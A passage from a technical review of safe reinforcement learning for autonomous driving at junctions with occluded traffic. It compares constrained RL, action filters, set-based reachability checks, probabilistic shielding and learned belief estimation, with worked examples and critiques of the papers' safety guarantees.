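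Another option is to set a limit for each state. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes Feasible Actor-Critic, a method that replaces the single multiplier with one that depends on the state. This would stop an agent from always crossing blind at one junction out of twenty and driving carefully at the rest, but not from crossing blind at random 5% of the time at every junction, because the expected collision rate at each would still be 1%. If the agent treats what its sensors detect as the state, an empty road and a road with a hidden car share the same multiplier.

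Ho and colleagues instead apply the limit after every action and observation. They add the expected cost of the agent's past actions to that of its planned actions, and require the total to stay within the limit. Pulling out blind brings the total to at least 0.2, so a 1% limit forbids it no matter how rarely the agent would choose it. This is less strict than ruling out every possible crash, which they consider too conservative when the state is uncertain.

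Their method needs a model to calculate the agent's beliefs. If that model underestimates hidden traffic, the method can let the agent cross without seeing whether the road is clear, as the POMDP planners can.

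## Removing actions that predicted traffic makes unsafe

An action filter, unlike a limit on average cost, removes unsafe actions before every decision. David Isele, who had trained the network that learned to creep, built such a filter with two colleagues at Honda. Their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that new networks learned to turn at junctions under this filter without a recorded collision.

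### Predicting where each car could be

A filter has to look several seconds ahead, because a move that is harmless now can make a crash unavoidable later. A complete check would cover every combination of actions the road users could take. With four actions each, two cars have 16 combinations per step, and 25 steps of 0.2 seconds give about $10^{30}$ possible sequences. Isele and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each driver keeps to one simple manoeuvre for the whole crossing. They treat anything else the driver might do as uncertainty about the vehicle's position. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of cars and steps.

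At each step, the process runs as follows:

1. The sensors detect the surrounding vehicles, and a tracking program estimates the position and speed of each.
2. The filter projects each vehicle forward at constant speed.
3. It draws a region of uncertainty around each predicted position. The region starts at 2 metres and widens along a curve fitted to the errors of earlier constant-speed predictions, with a target of six standard deviations.
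4. It projects the ego vehicle along its own path at three possible accelerations: 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s².
5. If the ego vehicle's region overlaps another vehicle's at any time before the turn is complete, the filter removes that acceleration.
6. A deep Q-network chooses among the remaining accelerations and waiting, which is always available.

Suppose a car is 60 metres from the conflict zone and approaching at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), and the ego vehicle has to travel 8 metres to clear the zone. Suppose also that the uncertainty in the car's position after t seconds is 2 + 0.5t² metres, and that the ego vehicle's position has no uncertainty.

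| Acceleration | Time to clear | Other car's predicted travel | Uncertainty | Furthest it could get | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m/s² | 5.7 s | 75.8 m | 18.0 m | 93.8 m | Removed |
| 1.0 m/s² | 4.0 s | 53.6 m | 10.0 m | 63.6 m | Removed |
| 1.5 m/s² | 3.3 s | 43.8 m | 7.3 m | 51.1 m | Allowed |

Only the fastest start remains, because a gentler one would keep the ego vehicle in the other car's path for longer.

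The filter could drive the car without any learning, by waiting when it predicts a collision and going otherwise. Isele and colleagues added a network because the best choice among safe actions depends on the traffic. A driver in heavy traffic may have to accept a gap with a few metres to spare, but on a quiet road the driver loses little time by letting one more car pass.

### Two goals and no recorded collisions

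The new networks' rewards encouraged gentler driving than Isele's earlier network, which had learned to pull out very close behind passing cars. One network earned 1 for completing the turn and lost 0.1 for every step in which another vehicle was braking, so two seconds of braking cancelled the reward. The other earned $0.1(d-10)$ for completing the turn, where $d$ was its smallest distance in metres from any other vehicle, up to a maximum of 50. It therefore earned 1 at 20 metres and lost 0.6 at 4 metres. The penalty for running out of time was 1, 5 or 10 in different runs.

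Each network trained on 20,000 simulated attempts. The ego vehicle started from rest and had 20 seconds from the moment the filter first allowed it to go. It never came closer than 4 metres to another vehicle in training. After about 7,000 attempts, the network rewarded for distance rarely crossed within 10 metres of another car and more often kept a distance of around 20 metres. It also ran out of time more often.

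In tests of 1,000 runs, this network kept much further from other vehicles than a random choice among the permitted actions did. It also did much better than a fixed rule with a wider safety margin. In sparse traffic it often waited briefly after the filter allowed it to go, but in dense traffic it usually went at the first opportunity. The network rewarded for avoiding braking caused less braking but came closer to other cars. It entered at the front of a gap, just behind the car that had passed, while the distance network aimed for the middle.

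If every attempt had ended in a crossing, 20,000 attempts without a crash would put the average crash rate during training below about 0.015%. Some attempts timed out, so the limit is slightly higher. The simulated drivers could also brake for the ego vehicle, which may have prevented some crashes.

Isele and colleagues then tested the distance network, which had learned entirely in simulation, on a real car with six laser sensors and three radars. The car made left turns at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. The paper does not report how many turns the car made, nor any distances or failures, so the test shows that the system could run on a real vehicle but provides little evidence of how safe it was.

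A filter can also protect a controller that learned without one. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) tests a controller trained on stored data at an intersection with three, four and five vehicles. The controller caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 of 100 test cases, respectively, and in none once the filter was added. The filter intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

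### How much the probability bound promises

Isele and colleagues support their filter with a bound on the probability that another vehicle leaves its predicted region. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a value falls at least $k$ standard deviations from the mean is at most $1/k^2$, whatever the shape of the distribution. The largest error over a whole trajectory is not normally distributed, so they cannot use the tighter bound that a normal distribution would give. They halve the Chebyshev bound to $1/(2k^2)$ because only errors towards the ego vehicle are dangerous.

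They then split the variation in a vehicle's path into deliberate control, with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and random noise, with a standard deviation of 3. Together these give 5 metres, since $4^2+3^2=5^2$. The safety margin is three times that, or 15 metres. They also assume that the other driver acts to avoid a collision and gains another 8 metres. Noise would then have to cover 23 metres to breach the margin:

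$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{15+8}\right)^2\approx 0.85\%$$

This figure depends on the other driver helping. If the driver instead moves 8 metres towards the ego vehicle, perhaps by speeding up without having noticed it, noise has to cover only 7 metres:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{15-8}\right)^2\approx 9.2\%$$

Halving Chebyshev's bound also assumes that errors are symmetric, so that a vehicle is as likely to be too close as too far away. Without that assumption, the standard one-sided bound is Cantelli's inequality, $1/(1+k^2)$, which gives 1.7% for the helpful driver and 15.5% for the other.

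These percentages are for one vehicle, and the bound for several vehicles is the sum of their individual percentages. With five vehicles, the 0.85% becomes 4.3%. The filter in the experiments was more conservative than this example because its target was six standard deviations. A margin of 30 metres would reduce the two single-vehicle percentages to 0.31% and 0.93%.

These figures are all upper limits on the rate of leaving the predicted region, which need not end in a crash, and the true rates may be far lower. But 0.85% is a weak guarantee, because a car that made ten such turns a day could have a breach about every 12 days and still satisfy the bound.

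The filter gives no bound for a car hidden behind a van, because it predicts only the vehicles that the sensors have detected. The network receives the same detections, so it cannot compensate. Neither of its rewards penalizes collisions, so training does little to make it cautious where the filter detects no danger. The problem did not arise in training because the simulator gave the ego vehicle a clear view in both directions.

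### Checking every motion the assumptions allow

A group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) uses set-based prediction, which calculates the whole area that a vehicle could occupy at each future time instead of predicting its most likely motion. The calculation assumes limits on the vehicle's speed and acceleration and a driver who obeys the traffic rules. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff (2023) class the Honda filter among those that predict the most likely behaviour, and argue that such filters cannot guarantee safety because real drivers may behave quite differently.

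Constant-speed prediction and a set-based check can lead to different decisions about a slow car. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the conflict zone and moving at 2 m/s, as if its driver were about to turn off the main road. With the uncertainty from the earlier example, the constant-speed prediction has it covering at most 14 metres in the 3.3 seconds that the ego vehicle needs, so the filter would allow the start. But if the car accelerated at 8 m/s², the maximum in the TUM group's urban study, it would arrive in about two seconds, so a set-based check would remove the action. Few cars can accelerate that hard, but the check also covers a driver who decides not to turn.

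Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, built this prediction into a safety layer for a learning agent. The agent has 63 actions, each a combination of lane, direction and acceleration, and usually chooses a new one every 0.4 seconds. For each meaningful action, the layer plans a short path and attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre, which is either full braking to a stop or full acceleration out of the junction followed by a stop. The agent may choose the action only if the path and the manoeuvre are both safe. If no action meets both conditions, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from its previous choice, and the agent receives a penalty.

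The purpose of the fail-safe manoeuvre is to keep the car in an invariably safe state, from which it can remain safe indefinitely. A car speeding towards a wall may not have hit anything yet, but it has left that state once it can no longer stop or swerve in time. To save computation, the layer uses a smaller group of states called the invariably safe braking set. Within a lane, this contains the positions and speeds at which the ego vehicle obeys the speed limit and could stop behind the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked as hard as possible. Wang and Althoff give the required distance as

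$$d_{\text{safe}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2a_{\text{lead}}}+v\,t_{\text{react}}\right)$$

where $v$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ are the two speeds, $a$ and $a_{\text{lead}}$ are the strongest braking rates, and $t_{\text{react}}$ is the ego vehicle's reaction time. At 50 km/h behind a car doing 36 km/h, with both braking at 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the distance is 10 metres.

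At a junction, the layer calculates the earliest time each vehicle could reach the conflict zone, and counts the zone as occupied from then on. The ego vehicle must either leave the zone before that time or be able to stop before entering it.

### Results on recorded urban traffic

Krasowski and colleagues tested the layer on nearly 5,000 scenarios recorded by drone at three junctions in Aachen, Germany. In each, they replaced one vehicle with the agent. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios in which the agent reached its goal, followed by the percentage in which it caused a collision.

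| Safety checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.9 / 4.1 | 44.4 / 7.2 | 75.0 / 1.4 |
| Lane only | 75.8 / 1.9 | 54.6 / 4.6 | 71.2 / 2.4 |
| Junction only | 43.3 / 4.5 | 30.4 / 4.9 | 51.7 / 2.4 |
| Both | 29.9 / 0 | 25.3 / 0 | 28.8 / 0 |

With both checks, the agent caused no collisions in the training scenarios either, but it reached its goal in less than a third of runs. Krasowski and colleagues attributed this mainly to cautious settings. They had left out a fourth, more complex junction because the agent mostly stopped there.

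An agent that rarely gets through a junction has fewer chances to crash, but that does not fully explain the absence of collisions. The agent with only the junction check also made slow progress but still caused collisions at all three locations.

The lane check alone helped the agent reach its goal more often at two locations. This fits the conclusion of *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that removing invalid actions speeds up learning. The full layer removed so many actions that it hindered the agent's progress.

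The zeros cover only collisions that the agent caused, which excludes, for example, a recorded vehicle driving into the agent from behind. The TUM group calls this standard "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident as long as others keep to the assumed rules.

### Extending the guarantee to unseen road

The Aachen tests did not include hidden traffic. The agent received the exact position and speed of nearby vehicles, and Krasowski and colleagues removed pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings. They also discarded scenarios in which another vehicle appeared close to the agent during its first planning cycle, because the layer could not have allowed for that vehicle in its first check. The layer has the same problem when a car emerges from behind a van.

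Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, account for hidden traffic by placing phantom road users wherever a route crosses the edge of the visible area. Each phantom vehicle represents all speeds from zero to 20% above the speed limit. They tested this at a simulated junction where two vehicles and a cyclist blocked the view and the sensors had a range of 33 metres. The method added three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles.

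They also ran the prediction in a BMW on four 17-kilometre drives around Munich. The system planned safe paths only afterwards, from the recordings, because the authorities had not yet approved it for driving. The visible area was a fixed rectangle without occlusions, so the phantoms represented traffic beyond the sensors' range rather than traffic hidden by obstacles.

Real road users did not always fit the assumptions. Pedestrians appeared to exceed the assumed acceleration limit in 6.9% of cases, and vehicles went more than 20% over the speed limit in 0.2%. Most violations of the assumptions came from measurement errors or an incomplete map. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the group's software for these predictions, drops an assumption for any road user who violates it. This enlarges the area that the road user might occupy and leaves the ego vehicle less room.

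*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) reports that a planner using set-based prediction for vehicles hidden behind obstacles prevented all collisions in three intersection scenarios and still made reasonable progress. The paper proposes narrowing down the possible hidden vehicles by tracking what the sensors saw earlier. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) does this by discarding any hidden position that a vehicle could not have reached without being seen.

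Krasowski and colleagues did not train their agent with phantoms. Adding them to the same layer could only remove more actions, and the agent already struggled to get through junctions where it could see everything. Narrowing down where hidden traffic could be would help, but the ego vehicle can't do this when it has just arrived and has no earlier view to draw on.

### Newer filters

Wang and Althoff replaced the list of 63 actions with continuous control. Their safety layer changes an unsafe plan to the nearest safe one instead of removing it. The agent caused no collisions in training, learned much faster than an unfiltered agent and performed as well in the end. But they tested it only on recorded motorway traffic, where nobody crosses the ego vehicle's path. Each check took 0.47 seconds on average, longer than the 0.4 seconds between plans, although they expect faster code to shorten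 the checks.

The TUM group has since applied the same kind of check to a language model. In *SanDRA* (2025), Lin, Illing and Althoff ask the model to rank possible driving actions, and the system carries out the first one that passes. In one example, the model was told to drive faster as the car approached a junction with traffic lights. The check rejected its first two choices, which both involved moving into the right-hand lane, because they led to a collision. The third, slowing down in the current lane, was safe for the planned period but failed when the check also covered traffic rules, so the car had to brake to a stop. Lin and colleagues stress that the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurate the predictions of other road users are.

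*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) deals with excessive caution by having vehicles share information. Each vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and route. A filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a stop, and adjusts each chosen action as little as possible to keep that option safe. In traffic based on recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout, the filtered policies had no collisions and cut median travel time by 14% compared with the human drivers.

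The filter also prevented collisions during further training on new maps. During the initial training, however, its safety measure was only part of the reward, so nothing blocked unsafe actions. The guarantee assumes that communication never fails and that any vehicle appearing later leaves enough room to avoid a collision. The filter would account for a car behind the van if that car broadcast its position, but not for an older car without a transmitter.

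## Calculating safe actions before training and estimating what is hidden

The filters described so far predict the surrounding traffic again before every decision. A designer can instead do most of the computation in advance, by calculating how safe each action is in every situation the car might meet and storing the results in a table. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues built such a filter for a left turn at a T-junction in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which they first presented in 2018.

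Bouton and colleagues used model checking, a family of methods for proving that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. They required the ego vehicle to have a probability above 0.9999 of reaching a point 20 metres from the junction without colliding with anyone. Unlike the TUM group, they accepted a small risk, because a strict rule may leave no permitted action when other road users are hard to predict.

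### The best chance of getting across

The table has an entry $P(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. It gives the highest achievable probability of getting across without a collision if the ego vehicle takes action $a$ now and then drives as safely as possible. Value iteration computes the entries in rounds. Goal states start at 1 and all others at 0, and each round applies

$$P_{k+1}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'}P_k(s',a')$$

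where $T$ is the transition function of the MDP. Goal states stay at 1 and collision states at 0. After $k$ rounds, each entry is the best chance of getting across within $k$ steps.

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting at the line with a clear view of one approaching car. If it goes while the other car is far, its probability of getting across is 0.999 rather than 1, because the other driver might speed up. The probability is 0.4 if the other car is near and 1 if it has passed. During each step that the ego vehicle waits, the other car moves from far to near, or from near to past.

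| Other car | Go | Wait, round 1 | Wait, round 2 | Wait, round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far | 0.999 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Near | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Past | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In round 2, waiting while the car is far away has a value of only 0.4, because the ego vehicle would have one step left and would have to go while the car was near. With a third step, it could wait again. At a threshold of 0.9999, the filter then removes "go" unless the car has passed. At a threshold of 0.99, the filter would also allow "go" while the car is far away.

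Stopping this calculation early makes the filter too cautious, because the values only rise. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out that when ordinary value iteration is used to calculate the probability of a crash, it approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early makes actions look safer than they are.

### Turning a junction into a table

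Bouton and colleagues needed a finite number of states for their table, so they divided positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 2 m/s for vehicles and 1 m/s for pedestrians. This gave 204 states for the ego vehicle, 793 for the other car and 145 for a pedestrian, or about 23.5 million combinations.

In the first paper, they split this joint problem into one with only a car (about 162,000 states) and one with only a pedestrian (about 30,000), and solved each separately. They permitted an action only if it passed in both. If none did, the ego vehicle braked hard, which they describe as always safe in their scenario.

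This shortcut has the same weakness as the Karlsruhe team's risk formula, because an action can pass both checks even when each requires a different follow-up, such as accelerating away from the car and braking for the pedestrian.

The grid also introduces errors, because the program estimates the value for a position between grid points by taking a weighted average of the nearby entries. Halfway between entries of 1 and 0.9996, for instance, it gets 0.9998 and removes the action. The true value may differ, and an error of 0.0001 is as large as the entire risk the threshold permits. Bouton and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold to compensate.

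The table also depends on the traffic model that supplies $T$. In this model, pedestrians walk at 1 m/s, give or take 1 m/s at random. The other driver gives way to pedestrians, follows a time-to-collision rule at the junction, and speeds up or slows down at random by up to 1 m/s². If there is no car or pedestrian, one appears with probability 0.7 at each step, at the start of a lane or at a crosswalk. Bouton and colleagues stress that the model must be conservative for the results to hold on a real road.

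### Exploring among the permitted actions

The learning agent is a deep Q-network with four actions: brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. It explores with an epsilon-greedy policy, and the filter limits both its random and its best-rated choices to the permitted actions. If no action passes the threshold, the agent takes the safest one. The same restrictions apply after training.

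The filter also makes the reward easier to design, because the reward only has to encourage the agent to cross quickly. Bouton and colleagues also trained agents without the filter, using collision penalties between 1 and 5. With a penalty of 5, the agent never left its starting position. A penalty of 1.5 gave the safest policy that was no slower than picking permitted actions at random, but the agent still crashed.

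The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the average number of steps needed to cross.

| Policy | Pedestrian only | Car only | Car and pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rule | 0.05 / 41.8 | 2.18 / 26.6 | 3.62 / 42.1 |
| Learning, no filter | 0.63 / 22.7 | 0.20 / 14.8 | 0.96 / 22.2 |
| Random permitted actions | 0 / 77.1 | 0 / 76.3 | 0 / 87.3 |
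| Learning with filter | 0 / 17.2 | 0 / 22.4 | 0 / 28.5 |

The policy that picked permitted actions at random never crashed either, so the safety came from the filter. Learning made the crossings faster, cutting the time by two thirds compared with random choice when both a car and a pedestrian were present. Learning with the filter took about six more steps than learning without it.

The filtered agent did not crash during its million steps of training either. At 28 to 87 steps per crossing, that is roughly 11,000 to 35,000 attempts. An unfiltered agent that crashed in 1% of those attempts would have had more than a hundred collisions.

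The tests are too short to confirm the threshold of 0.9999. By the $3/n$ rule, 10,000 runs without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about 0.03%, three times the 0.01% that the threshold allows. A policy that crashed in 0.01% of runs would have a 37% chance of completing all 10,000 without a crash. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that collisions might occur in a longer test. Their simulator also used the same description of traffic as the filter, so a longer test would not reveal a mistake in that description.

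### Small risks that add up

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole crossing to the same figure. The entry $P(s,a)$ assumes that the ego vehicle drives as safely as possible after action $a$, but the agent may follow it with another slightly risky action. If each of 28 steps carried an immediate crash risk of 0.01%, just at the edge of what the filter permits, the total would be

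$$1-0.9999^{28}\approx 0.28\%$$

Bouton and colleagues write that their method transfers the guarantee to the trained policy. This calculation shows that the guarantee does not necessarily transfer, although nothing in their tests suggests that the agent came close to the worst case.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation in its own filter, which ignores the risk that an agent has already taken. It also shows that a filter can fail if it looks too few steps ahead. In one test, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a filter that looked 75 steps ahead, the trained agent had a 40.1% chance of ending up in an unsafe state. Looking 100 steps ahead reduced this to zero. The filter for the T-junction avoids this failure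 because it sets no limit on the number of steps.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve the problem of accumulated risk by giving the agent a risk budget. When the agent picks an action, it also assigns a share of the remaining budget to each state that might follow. The average of these shares, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget, and no share may be smaller than the lowest risk achievable from that state. An agent with a budget of 0.01% could take an action with an immediate crash risk of 0.009%, but would then have only about 0.001% left. They prove that the total risk stays within the budget during and after training if the transition probabilities are known.

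Brorholt and colleagues relax that last requirement. Their agent is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, which it estimates from experience. In their standard setting, the program recalculates the filter every 1,000 training episodes. In a test where the agent had to collect rewards near a dangerous gravity well, the policy trained without a filter had a 99.2% chance of an unsafe run, compared with about 4% for the policy trained with the adaptive filter.

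A cautious filter can prevent the agent from gathering evidence that an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the random exploratory actions, 5% of the total, bypass the filter. At a blind junction, some of these actions would be departures that the filter is supposed to prevent.

### Estimating what is behind an obstacle

The table gives the right answer only if the ego vehicle knows which state it is in, which it does not when a van at the corner blocks its view. Bouton and colleagues dealt with hidden traffic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* by adding a component that estimates what the sensors miss.

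The component consists of five recurrent neural networks, which carry memory from one observation to the next. Every tenth of a second, each network receives 16 numbers describing the observed ego vehicle, car, pedestrian and obstacle. It outputs ten numbers, which give an estimated state for the car and the pedestrian and the probability that each is present. Together, the five sets of estimates form the agent's belief.

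Bouton and colleagues trained the networks on 3,000 simulated trajectories, about 33 hours of traffic, with one obstacle at a random place beside the road. The simulator recorded the true positions of all road users, including those behind the obstacle, and training reduced the squared difference between these positions and the networks' estimates. Each network learned from a different part of the data, so their estimates differ most when the observations are least informative.

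In one example, the ego vehicle waits at the line beside an obstacle. The estimated probability that a car is hidden behind the obstacle rises over time, because cars in the simulator arrive at a constant rate. When a car emerges, the five estimates converge on its true position.

The networks learn that arrival rate from the training data, whereas Hubmann had to choose one for his planner. A rate learned on a quiet simulated road would still be too low for a busy real one. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that a standard tracking method could have done the same job in their simulator, where the traffic model was known, but they did not compare the two.

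Minimising squared error can also produce a misleading estimate when a hidden car could be in several places. If the car is equally likely to be 10 or 50 metres away, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is 30 metres. Five networks could all predict 30 metres even though the car would never be there. A car 30 metres away may leave enough time to cross when one 10 metres away would not.

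### Splitting a busy scene

In this second paper, Bouton and colleagues solved the joint problem of one car and one pedestrian, which has about 23 million states. Adding another car would multiply the number of states by several hundred, so they split busier scenes into small problems, each with one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle. The program looks up every combination and, for each action, takes the lowest safety probability and the lowest Q-value.

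The list of road users always includes one extra car and one extra pedestrian that the sensors have not detected. Two visible cars, one visible pedestrian and one obstacle so give $3\times2\times1=6$ small problems. If an action has a success probability of 0.99999 in five of them and 0.998 in the sixth, the filter removes the action.

The undetected car keeps the agent from treating an empty-looking road as certainly empty. But the traffic model adds new cars at the start of a lane, so the recurrent networks have to account for a car that is already halfway along and hidden by a van.

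Bouton and colleagues warn that taking the minimum may be too conservative in crowded scenes. That is plausible for the Q-values, but the minimum safety probability can be too optimistic. If five cars each add a separate crash risk of 0.009%, each small problem passes the 0.9999 threshold, but the total risk is about 0.045%, above the 0.01% that the threshold allows.

The number of lookups grows in proportion to the number of cars. With one pedestrian and more than seven cars in the scene, a decision took longer than the planned tenth of a second on their computer. They expected that running the lookups in parallel or deciding less often would solve this.

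### Five scenarios, one with a hidden car

Bouton and colleagues tested the complete system at a T-junction in five scenarios.

| Scenario | Other road users | Sensors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | One car going straight | Noisy |
| Occlusion | One car, hidden at the start | Noisy, view blocked |
| Interaction with a pedestrian | One car and one pedestrian | Perfect |
| Interaction with the ego vehicle | One car turning left | Perfect |
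| Busy junction | Streams of cars and pedestrians | Noisy, view blocked |

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in position and 0.5 m/s in speed, and the sensors missed a visible road user 10% of the time. In the occlusion scenario, the obstacle always hid the approaching car at first. The hand-written rule had fewer collisions there when it used the networks' estimates instead of the raw observations. The policy learned with the filter had no collisions in 10,000 runs and took about as long to cross as the other policies.

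The filtered policies had no collisions in any of the five scenarios. One of these policies was the hand-written rule combined with the filter, so the learned policy was not needed for safety. Learning was more useful at the busy junction, where the learned policies crossed about twice as fast as the rules.

The occlusion scenario was a fairly gentle test. The hidden car started at no more than 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. The ego vehicle needs 2.8 seconds to drive 8 metres from rest at its strongest acceleration. In that time, a car travelling at 8 m/s covers about 23 metres, so a short view of the road is enough. The scenario also had only one hidden car and no other traffic, while Creep-and-Go was tested in much denser traffic, so their crash rates are not comparable.

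Bouton and colleagues trained the agent with perfect observations of one car and one pedestrian, so it met no hidden traffic while learning to drive. They added the recurrent networks afterwards. During training, the filter protected the agent only from road users it could see.

### A guarantee for a car that can see everything

The filter's safety probabilities apply to a driver who always knows where everyone is, in traffic that behaves as the model predicts. Even when combined with a belief, they do not guarantee safety for a driver with a blocked view.

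Suppose that if the ego vehicle moves forward now, one step later it must either accelerate clear of the lane or brake. Two hidden situations are equally likely. In one, only accelerating is safe, and in the other, only braking is. A driver who could see which situation was real would always choose correctly, so the table's entry for moving forward is 1 in both situations, and the average over the belief is also 1. A driver who still cannot see this after moving has only a 50% chance of choosing correctly.

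This is the same optimism as in QMDP, which assumes that the full state will be visible one step from now. Bouton and colleagues used QMDP to choose among the permitted actions, but with the filter, the optimism affects the estimates of both safety and reward. Good estimates from the recurrent networks reduce the problem, but the clean runs in the occlusion scenario are an experimental result that the 0.9999 threshold does not guarantee.

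In *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020), Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer later computed the probability of success for beliefs instead of fully known states. The exact problem is undecidable in general, so their method calculates upper and lower bounds. Bouton's thesis, *Safe and scalable planning under uncertainty for autonomous driving* (2020), combines this work with the filters and the scene decomposition, and evaluates all of it in simulation.

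### When looking happens by itself

QMDP assigns no value to improving the agent's view. Bouton and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to at a junction, because a car that moves towards its goal will see more of the road anyway. The approach seems to have worked in their occlusion scenario, where the reward for reaching the goal is worth more the sooner the car arrives, so the car has a reason to edge forward. In the blind T-junction, by contrast, waiting carried the smaller penalty.

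*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) similarly argues that QMDP is suitable because the car controls only its speed and changing speed does not gather information. But slowing down does give a car more time to watch the edge of an obstacle before it reaches the crossing.

The argument fails when driving along the route does not open up the view in time. The simulator drew its lines of sight from the front of the ego vehicle. Sensors on the roof of a real car are further back, so the bumper could be in the lane before they had a view past the van. Moving forward also helps little if the obstacle is a lorry moving alongside. In other cases the car has to shift sideways, as in Hubmann's test.

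*Vec-QMDP* (2026) still uses the QMDP approximation for real-time planning. The planner gets its belief about other road users' future paths from a neural network that predicts trajectories. It chooses among nine manoeuvres, because it can follow each of three routes with no shift or with a shift of one metre to the left or right. A shift could reveal a car behind a van, but QMDP would choose it only if it was worthwhile for another reason.

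Other drivers' intentions can also stay hidden when the road is in full view. To find out whether another driver will give way, a driver may have to edge forward and watch the response. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, notes that one junction method cannot plan such actions and performs poorly when it needs to reduce uncertainty about a driver's intentions before acting.

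### Memory inside the policy

Bouton and colleagues kept the networks that estimate hidden traffic separate from the policy. A simpler design gives the policy a memory and lets it learn what to remember. Tram, Jansson and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning*, tested this design on junctions with up to four other cars. The hidden part of the state was each driver's intention. Some drivers never gave way, some always did, and some slowed down without stopping.

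Tram and colleagues trained an agent to choose between keeping its speed, stopping before the junction and keeping its distance from a particular car. One version of its network had a recurrent layer and learned from sequences of four observations, while the other used only the latest observation. Both received the speed and acceleration of every visible car.

| Network | Success | Collision | Out of time |
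| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With memory | 98% | 0.85% | about 1.2% |
| Without memory | 87.5% | 1.75% | about 10.8% |

Memory halved the collision rate, but most of the improvement in success came from fewer runs timing out. An agent that could follow a driver's behaviour over several observations was better at judging when it could go.

Tram and colleagues counted a collision when the safety areas around two cars overlapped, so some of these collisions would have been near misses. They expected a separate safety system to intervene in such cases on a real car. Their method did not restrict the agent's actions during training. The agent learned from a penalty of 2 for each collision.

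*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) reports a larger effect for a simulated drone that had to avoid other aircraft. The number of aircraft rose as the drone's success rate improved. Without memory, the drone never advanced past the stage with three other aircraft, where it succeeded in only about 10% of runs. With a recurrent network, it reached the final stage, which had ten. Tests of the network's internal state showed that it retained information that was no longer in the current observation.

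### Recent work on learned beliefs

Most recent driving systems learn from recordings, which often contain no label for a road user who is completely hidden. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BeyondSight* that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings, were unobservable at any given moment. They filled in the missing stretches of each road user's path using sensor recordings from before and after, then trained a network to keep track of those that disappeared from view.

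Papais and colleagues added a memory component that carried the network's estimates forward in time, but with the standard labels the network still detected no hidden road users. With the completed labels and the full design, its average precision for hidden road users rose from 0 to 0.249, where 1 is perfect.

Papais and colleagues also selected 600 moments when a hidden road user would come close to the ego vehicle's planned path. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.163% to 0.08%. Rates this low in 600 samples mean very few collisions, so the halving is weak evidence. The test also only compared the planned paths with the recordings, so the car never drove them.

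Their network tracks only road users it has already seen, so it would not help with a car that was behind the van when the ego vehicle arrived. Its estimates can also become outdated if a hidden driver stops or turns. Recordings of dangerous encounters with hidden traffic are scarce. Jia and colleagues trained their risk map partly on artificial scenes from a generative model designed to produce realistic but hostile traffic.

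Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, compared learned memory with an explicit belief. In their simulation, a pedestrian came out from behind an obstacle and then hesitated, turned back, stopped suddenly, sped up or ran. A recurrent network trained by trial and error crashed in 27.5% of runs. A planner that kept a set of possible pedestrians in memory, and assigned value to finding out whether one was there, crashed in 5.3%. A rule that slowed the car near the obstacle crashed in 41.3%. The recurrent network was the fastest, at 4.2 seconds against 8.7 for the planner, but it followed nearly the same path whenever the pedestrian appeared. It avoided every pedestrian who ran out suddenly but failed when pedestrians behaved less directly.

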